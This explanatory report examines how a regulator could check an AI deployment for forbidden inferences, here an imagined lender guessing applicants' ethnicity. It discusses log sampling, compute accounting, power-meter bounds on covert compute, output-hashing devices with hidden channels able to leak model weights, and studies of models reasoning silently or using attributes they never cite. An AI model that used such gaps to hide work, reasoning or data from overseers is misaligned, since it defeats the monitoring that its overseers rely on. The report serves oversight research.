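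Gong and colleagues stress that the cryptography works correctly. A proof shows that some committed weights produce the given answer, but not that the weights are useful or that the provider did as much work as the architecture suggests. This matters to a regulator that adds up declared work to estimate how busy a company's chips were, because a model that takes less work than declared would leave chip time for undeclared runs.

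The attack depends on secret weights, and Gong and colleagues exclude public models. If the model is public, like Gemma, the lender's regulator can download it, compute the commitment itself and reject any other. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) also deals with public models. In its design, a trusted registrar receives the weights before anyone sends a request, checks their structure and fixes the commitment. The proof doesn't cover the conversion of text into lists of numbers, so someone still has to check that step.

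If a model is secret, someone the regulator trusts would have to examine its weights, and check more than the model's size. Even a proof about a full-sized model would not show whether its developer had trained it to give some applicants lower scores based on their surnames.

### How many records to check

If checking every record is too expensive, the regulator can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the regulator checks *k* of them. The chance that it picks no false record is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one is

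*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, the regulator has a 96% chance of catching a company that falsified 0.1% of its records. This chance barely depends on the size of the log if the log is much larger than the sample. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks of a large mixture-of-experts model, at 6,000 tokens each, would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even with an emulator, a few dozen server processors could run these checks in a day.

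Sampling is much less effective when the number of false records is small. For a log of 100 million records, the chances of finding at least one false record are:

| False records | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (0.1%) | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 (0.01%) | 27% | 96% |
| 1,000 (0.001%) | 3.1% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.0032% | 0.032% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single false record, the regulator would have to check 95 million.

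The formula holds only if every check of a false record exposes it. If a check detects a false record only half the time, for example because the answer is too short for DiFR, 3,200 checks have an 80% chance of catching falsification in 0.1% of records, instead of 96%.

The regulator must also choose the sample after it receives the root of the log. If the company derived the sample from the root instead, it could keep changing a meaningless random number in the log and recomputing the root until the sample contained no false records. With a 4% chance of escaping each time, this would take about 25 attempts on average. Proofs that work without a live verifier need extra checks to guard against this. *FlashProve-Next* allows for a cheating company making 2⁶⁴ attempts.

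### Which prohibitions sampling can police

Sampling suits prohibitions that a company would have to break often to gain anything. If the hosting company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of applications, 100 checks would catch it more than 99% of the time. If the lender secretly added an instruction about ethnicity to every thousandth request, the regulator would need a few thousand checks to be as likely to catch it.

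Random checks do not suit prohibitions that a single run can break, such as asking a model how to make a nerve agent or guessing the ethnicity of one particular applicant. If one of the roughly one million entries in the lender's log is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. That is unlikely to deter a curious employee who can alter the log.

This also limits what the regulator can conclude from searching the log. A classifier may read every entry, but someone can hide a query from it by falsifying a single entry. Re-execution will pass a forbidden query about ethnicity if it was logged honestly. To claim that nobody made even one forbidden query, the regulator has to repeat every logged run and judge whether each one was allowed.

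The lender's log is small enough for this. With DiFR, repeating a year of assessments would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or ten and a half hours on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Exact repeats take longer because the model has to generate each answer one token at a time, but they need no more chip time than the original runs did. With an emulator, the same work would take one server processor at least 108 days, or about four days if the regulator used 27 processors.

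For a large platform, repeating every logged run would take about as many chips as the service itself. Cankaya estimates that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, handles traffic requiring roughly 4 × 10²³ operations a day, which would need more than 11,000 such chips. A regulator of a platform that size could use sampling to check which models the platform runs, but would have to rely on attested software to check that no record was false.

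## Ruling out runs that were never logged

Verifiers can expose a false log entry by repeating the run it describes, but this check doesn't work for a run that was never logged. Evidence of an unlogged run has to come from the chips' capacity, their electricity supply or the cables that leave the building.

### Compute accounting

In *compute accounting*, the verifier subtracts the compute used by the logged runs it has checked from the chips' total capacity. It treats the remainder as room for *covert compute*, which is computation on monitored hardware that the prover did not declare. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and the verifier can account for 97% of their capacity over a month. The other 3% is equivalent to 30 chips running for a month. If a prohibited training run would need 500 chips for that long, it did not take place on these machines.

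Petrie and colleagues would build such an account from signed receipts. A *guarantee processor* inside each chip's enclosure sees all data and instructions going in and out of the chip and signs receipts for the chip's work. Guarantee processors can merge their receipts, so a developer can prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing what each chip contributed. To prove that it trained no model above a size limit, the developer shows that none of the receipts comes from training such a model and that together the receipts account for the full capacity of its data centres. The guarantee processor can also certify that a chip was idle or offline.

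The lender would depend heavily on these certificates of idleness. Suppose it runs Gemma on one A100, which can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its 2,900 daily assessments would use less than 0.2% of the chip's capacity, so receipts for that work would leave nearly the whole day unaccounted for.

A developer's account of its computation can also add up correctly and still be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre runs models for customers and 20% trains them, when the whole facility is training one model. The count of operations behind a particular result can also be too low if the developer labels input from another workload "external data", because the count then omits the operations that produced that input. The suggested remedy is to log a hash of such data and its size.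 In the lender's case, somebody could guess applicants' ethnicity on another machine and add the guesses to the approved system's input as one more column of applicant data. The log would show the column but not how it was made.

### Why honest accounts do not balance

Chips often do more arithmetic than a workload requires. During training, a model makes a forward pass through its layers, then a backward pass that works out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, but storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer who declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. Recomputation may account for the difference, but the developer could also use it as a false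 explanation for covert work.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a real training run in which the training software reported using 26% of the chips' capacity, while hardware counters showed 34%. The software's formula left out recomputation, which repeats the forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass, so recomputation raises the work in each training step from about three units to four. Correcting the formula brought the reported figure to 33%. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, even the remaining percentage point would be equivalent to the full capacity of 100 chips.

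The size of the gap between the operations a model requires and those the hardware performs depends on the software. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports a method that recomputes only selected activations. With this method, on a model with a trillion weights, the required operations took up 56.3% of the chips' capacity and the performed operations 57.0%. A verifier therefore has to inspect the code or repeat part of the run to learn which method the developer used before it can judge whether a gap is suspicious.

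Running a finished model leaves much of a chip's capacity for arithmetic unused, because the model's speed in writing an answer depends mainly on how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory. A verifier that counts operations will therefore find a large amount of unaccounted-for capacity, even on a chip that was busy all day. The verifier can count chip-hours instead, but then it has to show that no other job shared the chip during those hours.

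Keeping the links between groups of chips slow rules out a large training run, but not a query that fits on one chip. This method avoids the recomputation problem because it does not depend on declared totals.

### What a power meter can exclude

A power meter on the cable that feeds the chips gives the verifier evidence that does not pass through the prover's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight this limit is when the prover is trying to hide work. They assumed that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. The verifier has to confirm the second assumption by re-execution or a proof.

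The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. The verifier can therefore raise an alarm only if the measured energy exceeds the most that an honest run of the declared work could have used. If the declared work used less than that maximum, covert work may have used the difference without being detected.

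Kimpson and colleagues call the largest amount of covert compute that the meter cannot exclude β. They express it as a multiple of what the chip could do in the whole period:

β(h) = min[ h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov · C_max), (1 − h)γ ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- **h** is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses.
- **r_hi** and **r_lo** are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation.
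- **r_cov** is the lowest plausible energy per covert operation.
- **ΔE₀** is the uncertainty about energy that does not go into computing, such as what the chip draws when idle.
- **C_max** is the number of operations the chip could do in the period, in the number format of the declared work.
- **γ** is how many times faster the chip works in the covert number format than in the declared one.

The formula takes the smaller of two limits. The energy limit, before the comma, is the energy the verifier cannot account for divided by the energy each covert operation uses. It rises with *h*, because more declared work means more uncertainty about the energy it used. The time limit, (1 − h)γ, falls with *h*, because covert work can only use the time the declared work leaves free.

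### The measurements on an A100

On an A100 doing 16-bit work, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per declared operation. This range assumes the verifier has confirmed the number format, since energy per operation varied by a factor of 25 across all the formats they tested. The lowest energy for a covert operation was 0.51 picojoules, in an 8-bit format. The A100's published peak speed in that format is twice its 16-bit speed, so γ = 2. The power not used for computing was uncertain by 41.2 watts.

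The factor in front of *h* is (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or 2.14. For the overhead term, 312 trillion operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each would draw 159 watts, and 41.2/159 is 0.26. The bound for this chip is therefore

β(h) = min[ 2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h) ].

| Declared use of the chip (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
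| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The prover chooses how much declared work to run, so the verifier has to assume the worst case, which occurs when declared work is at 42%. At that level, the verifier cannot use the meter to rule out covert work amounting to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in 16-bit operations. The figure can exceed 1 because the covert work could use 8-bit operations, which the chip does twice as fast.

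The true limit is probably lower than 1.16. The formula assumes that the declared work, the covert work and the overhead are all as favourable to the prover as possible at once, and Kimpson and colleagues do not show that any real run can achieve this. They also used the chip's published speeds. With the speeds they measured, the bound falls to 0.91.

Tests of how much a prover could hide in practice compared honest runs with runs that included covert work and drew the same total energy. The largest amount of covert work in these tests was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, when declared work was at 21.6%. The formula gives 0.72 at that point. The worst case for a meter combined with a check on the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

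### Getting from 1.16 to 0.059

The verifier can tighten the bound if it knows more, or is willing to assume more. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Added condition | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Meter reading and confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work, with the chip's clock speed and use of memory known | 0.34 |
| Covert operations cost at least as much as in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
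| The chip was loaded and working throughout, never cold | 0.059 |

The verifier can measure the energy of the declared work directly by re-running it. The bound of 0.34 assumes that this measurement is accurate to within 0.05 picojoules per operation on the prover's chip. Different A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, but chips from different makers could differ more. The error might then be 0.2 picojoules per operation, which would raise the bound to about 0.54.

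The verifier also needs to know how fast the chip's clock was running, because the energy per operation changes with clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues know of no currently deployable way to observe this. Without the clock speed, re-running the work barely improves the bound, which stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but they leave that to future work.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming a more realistic energy use for covert work. The figure of 0.51 picojoules applies to operations that compute nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also measured two configurations of a layer from the 6.9-billion-weight model Pythia, converted to 8 bits and processing real text, and the more efficient one used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Using this higher figure is fairly plausible for the lender, because a forbidden query runs a language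 model. But they do not claim that every useful computation uses this much energy, and a different model might need less.

The last step reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 watts to 31.3 watts, because a chip that has been working cannot draw as little power as a cold one. Most of the resulting bound of 0.059 still comes from overhead. A trusted device that measured the overhead directly would lower the bound to 0.030.

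Assuming that covert work has to use 16-bit numbers lowers the original 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for hidden training, because 8-bit training is impractical for building the most capable models. It does not suit the lender, however, because finished models often run in 8 bits and a regulator looking for hidden queries therefore cannot exclude 8-bit work.

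All the figures come from one type of chip. Kimpson and colleagues could not control its clock, and they read its energy use from an on-chip counter because they had no external meter. An external meter would also register power lost in conversion and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty. Newer chips that support 4-bit numbers may also have a larger γ.

The pattern of power use over time may reveal more than the total does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could read the prover's code for a short period and record the power draw while approved work is running. After that, they would only check that the pattern still matches. This could expose a switch from serving customers to training, but probably not an ethnicity query to the approved model, because guessing an applicant's ethnicity from a loan application uses power in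 much the same way as assessing the application.

### Hashing everything that leaves the building

A covert run is of little use to the prover unless its result reaches somebody. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed a device that records all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, regardless of what the chips inside are doing. It handles outgoing traffic in three ways:

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as padding and port numbers. Where the new values have to be random, both parties contribute to them, so neither can choose the outcome.
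2. It holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.

The prover has to keep the data behind each hash. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that a declared run produces it. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical cables give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, and let both sides check that the device overwrites packets correctly.

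This would help the lender's regulator check that the log is complete. Suppose an employee in the lender's office sends an ethnicity query to the hosting company's machines, and the hosting company leaves it out of the log. The query and the answer pass through the device, so the regulator has hashes that match no log entry. The hosting company must then produce the text or explain why it cannot.

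The design does not cover everything. Cankaya and colleagues exclude these cases:

- **Undeclared hardware.** If the employee sends the query to another company's machines, it never reaches the device.
- **Other ways out of the building.** The design assumes that somebody physically monitors the site for hidden transmitters and for signals sent over power lines.
- **Messages going in.** Users can write whatever they like, so the device cannot stop them from hiding instructions in a request.
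- **Covert work whose results stay inside.** The device catches results on the way out, but does not detect the computation itself.
- **Whether the content is allowed.** Somebody still has to judge the text behind the hashes.

The device also leaves open the hidden channel in the answers themselves, which comes from the tolerance for rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could therefore leak

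200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that the prover controls every answer. For the lender, the same rate gives 10 bits in a 100-token assessment, five times what it takes to indicate one of four ethnic groups. If the verifier can repeat runs exactly, this channel shrinks towards zero.

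Some smaller channels would remain. Hardware sometimes fails in the middle of an answer, and a prover could stage such failures to send information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size could send about a thousand bits a day without exceeding a normal failure rate. That is too little to matter much for stealing a model, but enough to encode the ethnic groups of about 500 applicants.

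Nobody has yet tested the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Similar equipment already runs at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Machines that the verifier does not know about

Meters and network devices only cover machines that the verifier has found. To find the others, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres. AI chips come through a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. Hidden data centres may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several small sites.

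Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent *layers* of verification. Each one is meant to cover the whole task by itself, so that a failure in one does not leave a gap. The table shows how they deal with unlogged work:

| Layer | On known machines | On undeclared machines |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of all their work | Chips stop working without regular approval |
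| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Tamper-proof server cases block prohibited work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts compare readings with the declared work | Inspectors track samples of chips from factory to destruction |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report unlogged work | Staff report hidden sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers |
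| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Agencies use the same methods |

The layers depend on one another more than the table shows. Chips that stop working without approval are only useful if every chip has that feature, so someone first has to find the factories and any older chips. Baker and colleagues also expect that a prover could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they work best when a violation needs many participants.

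A secret data centre with thousands of chips would need builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but a lender's employee could use Gemma to guess one applicant's ethnicity without anyone's help. Baker and colleagues therefore think verification layers that rely on people are unlikely to be robust against small deployments. They think only chip security and network taps might cover these, provided that the model's weights never leave the monitored chips in readable form. Gemma cannot meet this condition, because anyone can download its weights.

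Tracking chips has a similar limit. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors check the location of 300 picked at random. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing if somebody has diverted 1,000 chips to a secret site, but only a 0.3% chance if one chip is missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests exempting most ordinary processors and graphics chips from tracking because they contribute little to large training runs. Those are the chips in office computers, and the small models that Dasanaike trained to guess ethnicity run on local hardware.

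### What nuclear inspectors are willing to conclude

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA also has to decide what it can say about undeclared facilities.

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), whether inspectors can rule out undeclared nuclear facilities depends on how much access a country gives. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the IAEA has very limited means of following up suspicions about such facilities. For countries with only this agreement, the IAEA can conclude that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, but it does not report that there are no undeclared facilities.

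Many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more of their nuclear buildings and activities and lets inspectors visit a very wide range of locations at 24 hours' notice. Even with this access, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify possible secret facilities, and these tips appear irreplaceable.

The lender's regulator could word its conclusion just as carefully. From the log and the meter, it might conclude that the declared machines ran only permitted queries, within a stated margin. To say that no machine anywhere ran a forbidden query, it would need the right to inspect the lender's offices, its staff's computers and its accounts with other AI providers, as well as some way of learning where to look.

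Nuclear inspectors have an important advantage over AI inspectors in that they can ignore losses of material far below the minimum needed for a bomb. Critics think the IAEA's estimates of this minimum are two to eight times too high, but they don't dispute that it exists. Large training runs also have a minimum size, but a forbidden query can be as short as a name and a question.

### From a training run to a single query

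A data centre with 10,000 A100s, each doing 312 trillion operations a second, can do 2.7 × 10²³ operations a day. In the best case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, 5.9% of these, or 1.6 × 10²², could be covert. A run of 1,000 tokens on a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the covert operations could include about 110 million such runs a day.

For comparison, a US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long covert work would take to reach that size:

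| Covert share of capacity | Runs of 1,000 tokens per day | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 (best case) | 110 million | 17 years |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | 790 million | 2.5 years |
| 1.16 (bound for the meter and format check) | 2.2 billion | 10.5 months |

These figures are rough because they multiply a result for one chip by 10,000, and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a bound for a whole facility, where chips share power and cooling. Chips also rarely reach their peak speed when a model is generating text, so the real number of runs would be lower, but even a tenth of the best case would allow 11 million runs a day.

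A verifier can therefore use accounting to rule out a large training run, at least if the verifier can meet the conditions for the lower bounds. Ruling out a single query would require an account accurate to one part in 1.9 billion. Better meters will not provide that accuracy as long as two chips of the same model differ by 2 to 3%.

Having only one chip does not help the lender much. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, a 600-token query to Gemma about one applicant takes about 36 joules. Querying it about all 2,900 of the day's applicants would add 1.2 watts to the chip's average power draw, well within the 41.2-watt uncertainty about its overhead. The lender could process all its applications in one hour and cut the chip's power for the other 23, which would rule out queries during those hours. But even in that one hour, about 4,000 queries would fit within the uncertainty about overhead.

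The regulator would do better to use the key broker to keep the applications unreadable outside approved software, so that covert runs lack the data they need.

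## Why the record of a run does not show what the model inferred

Suppose the hosting company's log is complete, the hardware attests which software ran, and the regulator has repeated every run. The regulator then knows exactly which questions the lender asked Gemma on these machines, but not whether Gemma inferred the applicants' ethnicity while assessing their loans.

### The same arithmetic, whatever the model concludes

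Gemma-3-12B is a *dense* model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. The number of operations therefore depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes, not on what they mean. A loan assessment with 500 tokens of input and 100 of output takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, whether or not the model recognises the applicant's ethnicity in the process. A separate query about ethnicity would use at least a little extra chip time, but an inference the model makes during the assessment without writing it out uses none, so even a perfect account of compute would show no unexplained chip time.

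Two very small networks can illustrate this. Network A is a version of the earlier program that guesses each applicant's ethnicity and then ignores the guess. It computes two numbers from each application:

- *h*₁ is four times the applicant's income minus the loan.
- *h*₂ is the probability, estimated from the name, that the applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group.

Network A's output is 1 · *h*₁ + 0 · *h*₂, and it approves the loan if the output is positive. Network B has the same layout, but the weights that produce *h*₂ are random, so its *h*₂ means nothing. For an applicant who earns £50,000 and asks for £180,000, *h*₁ is 20,000 in both networks. Even if *h*₂ is 0.9 in network A and 0.3 in network B, both networks output 20,000.

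The log entries for the two networks contain the same input and output. The hashes of the weights differ, but nobody can tell from a hash what the weights do. The attestation reports show the same software, and a proof covers the same list of multiplications. A power meter might register a tiny difference, because energy use depends slightly on the values being multiplied, but changing any word in the application has the same effect. All this evidence establishes that *y* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the network, *x* the application and *y* the decision. In network A, estimating ethnicity is part of *f*, so a flawless proof that *f* ran also proves that the forbidden inference took place, but the regulator cannot tell this from the proof.

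In a mixture-of-experts model, the activations determine which parts of the weights the model uses for each token, so a record of those parts could carry some trace of what the model inferred. A verifier would still have to find out what the use of a particular part means.

Timing is unlikely to help either. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) combined six signs of unwritten reasoning, including time per token, into one score. Before they corrected for answer length, the score was often high even for one-step sums and simple factual questions, which need no chain of reasoning. After the correction, time per token contributed little. The study was small, covering two models with 50 questions per test, and Singh and colleagues do not claim that their score proves hidden reasoning.

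### The activations are available, but their meaning is not

In one sense, the record does contain what the model inferred, because the weights and the text determine every activation, apart from rounding. An auditor who has both can recompute the activations months later, even if the hosting company never saved them. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers that passes through 24 layers (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*). An application of 500 tokens therefore produces about 35 million numbers, counting only those passed from one layer to the next.

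An auditor who relies on zero-knowledge proofs cannot examine the activations, because such proofs are designed to hide them. The proofs could also cover a further calculation on the activations, but someone would first have to decide what to calculate.

An inspector can search an ordinary program's code for a variable called "ethnicity", but a trained model's activations have no such labels, because training sets the weights automatically and nobody decides what each activation stands for. A concept also usually doesn't correspond to a single number. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a single neuron (one of the units that produce activations) typically performs several unrelated functions. The suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The 35 million numbers may therefore encode the applicant's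 inferred ethnicity without an auditor who has all of them recognising it.

### A step that appears nowhere in the log

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear case of silent inference in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

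To find out, they built a stand-in for the model with 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The trace led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there, together with features for capitals, to "Austin". Because the stand-in only approximates the model, they checked the result by changing activations in the real one:

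- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The last result is the most convincing, because changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Yet a log of the original run would contain the question and the word "Austin", neither of which mentions Texas.

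The trace also showed a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A loan model could similarly link a name to a decision both directly and through an inferred ethnicity in a single run.

A model can also represent an option that it does not use. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. It ended the line with "rabbit", so "habit" does not appear in the poem. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

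These examples were chosen from the cases where the method worked. It gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the model's computation. The examples show that silent inference happens, but not how often it happens.

### What models work out about people unasked

A conclusion about Texas is harmless, but models also draw conclusions about people. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a *user model* as the set of inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation.

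In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open model, Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the words of the conversations predict the same attributes almost as well without any language model. For age, both methods scored 0.98. The conversations came from role-played users whose wording revealed these attributes, so the high scores are weak evidence that Llama had inferred anything.

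Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment is harder to explain this way. They trained their probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users stated their gender, race and class outright, and mentioned other people with different attributes. They then applied the probes to messages in which users gave only a name. The probes had not been trained to sort names, so they could succeed only if a name produced activations similar to those for an explicit statement.

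In Magistral 24B, a French model, the probe correctly ranked a surname typical of Black Americans against one typical of White Americans 98.4% of the time. For gender from first names, the figure was 98.9%. The same pattern appeared in three other open models. The names were among the most typical of each group, so less typical names would probably give lower scores. The only racial categories tested were Black and White.

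Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also changed the activations along the direction for race. When they then asked a model to guess where a user's parents came from, its answer shifted from Nigeria towards France, or the other way round. The models can therefore use information about race, at least when a question calls for it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested the behaviour of GPT-5, whose activations are not public. GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when it had a note about the user's favourite sports, it recommended stereotypically male jobs in 82.7% of cases if the sports were associated with men and in 62.5% if they were associated with women. A log of these conversations would contain a sport and a job, with no mention of gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the model inferred the user's gender. This is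 plausible, but the model may instead have linked certain sports directly to certain jobs, and we cannot tell which from its answers.

Other experiments have found weaker signals:

- In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes tried to tell whether the name at the end of a message was male or female. Their accuracy peaked at 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The probes read an average over the whole message, which may have diluted the effect of a single name.
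- In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), which used existing datasets of conversations, probes for users' demographics beat simple guessing only in some of the later layers.

A successful probe can also detect something other than the attribute it is named for. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained probes on patient records to recognise race from indirect clues, such as a patient's language or country. The probe for White patients relied on neurons linked to Russia and eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data. If a probe finds a similar pattern in a loan model, the regulator has to decide whether the model inferred the applicant's ethnicity or only their language.

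Most of these studies concern the person talking to the model, whereas the lender's model reads about the applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment also had a model read about applicants, and its activations differed with the race associated with the applicant's name. That experiment and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's make it likely that a model reading names encodes something close to ethnicity without being asked, though how strongly depends on the model and the text.

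### Whether written reasoning would reveal it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log should include this text. If a model writes "the applicant's name suggests that she is Nigerian", the regulator has found a breach without looking at any activations.

Some models do write down what they infer about a person. In the tests in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, 6% of GPT-4.1's responses cited one race-related attribute, compared with 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. Grok's responses sometimes included a guess at an applicant's background based on the name and, in the loan task, described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Even if the details were irrelevant, a lender that promised its model would not infer ethnicity has broken that promise.

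Other models let an attribute affect the decision without citing it. QwQ-32B approved loans 2.2 percentage points more often when the applicant had a name associated with an ethnic minority. It cited the applicant's apparent ethnicity in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed, the study's limit for counting an attribute as unstated. This result is closest to the lender's case because the model had to infer ethnicity from the name.

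In the test of Claude Sonnet 4, the applicant's religion was stated explicitly. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio insurmountable for one applicant and acceptable for the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a regulator who read only that one.

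Written reasoning can therefore reveal a breach, but finding no breach in it does not show that the lender kept its promise. In the opinion paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its activations and treat the written version as a partial account. Wang accepts that the text matters more in systems that force the answer to depend on it. The lender could build such a system by having the model write down the applicant's income and debts, then applying a fixed formula to those figures to make the decision. An unwritten inference would then have fewer ways to affect the decision, but the model could still make one while reading the application.

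### Computation behind meaningless text

Some experiments go further and remove the written reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) showed 13 models ten solved examples, then had them answer questions immediately. In a second version, they put *filler*, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between each question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem. But a model computes activations for every token it reads, including filler, and can use them when it answers.

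Baherwani and colleagues looked for three signs of what they call invisible reasoning:

1. Accuracy improves with filler.
2. The improvement depends on which filler they use.
3. Different models do best with different fillers.

The third sign is meant to rule out that the meaning of the filler is what helps, since the numbers from 1 to 100 mean the same to every model. They used three tasks, namely multiplying four-digit numbers, solving sums with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Most models could already count variables almost perfectly, so the comparison across models covers only the first two. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

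| Model | Nested sums, no filler | Nested sums, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Their main result is a gain of up to 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the nested sums, but researchers cannot insert the filler themselves through its interface, which may have distorted the result. GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task.

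In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers and also follow a rule in its standing instructions, which was to answer "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed the rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its other multiplications were equally accurate in both conditions. Filler did not significantly help with two harder rules. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd-product rule, but its multiplication became much worse, so it had probably found a shortcut.

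In a complete log, the regulator would see the instruction about odd products and the string of numbers, but not the model checking whether a product was odd, because the model does this in its activations.

These experiments do not show exactly how filler helps. In one set-up, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from using information from the question. Accuracy still improved, so at least part of the benefit in that case must have come from something other than work on the problem. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers do not claim that a model could use filler to deceive a monitor in practice.

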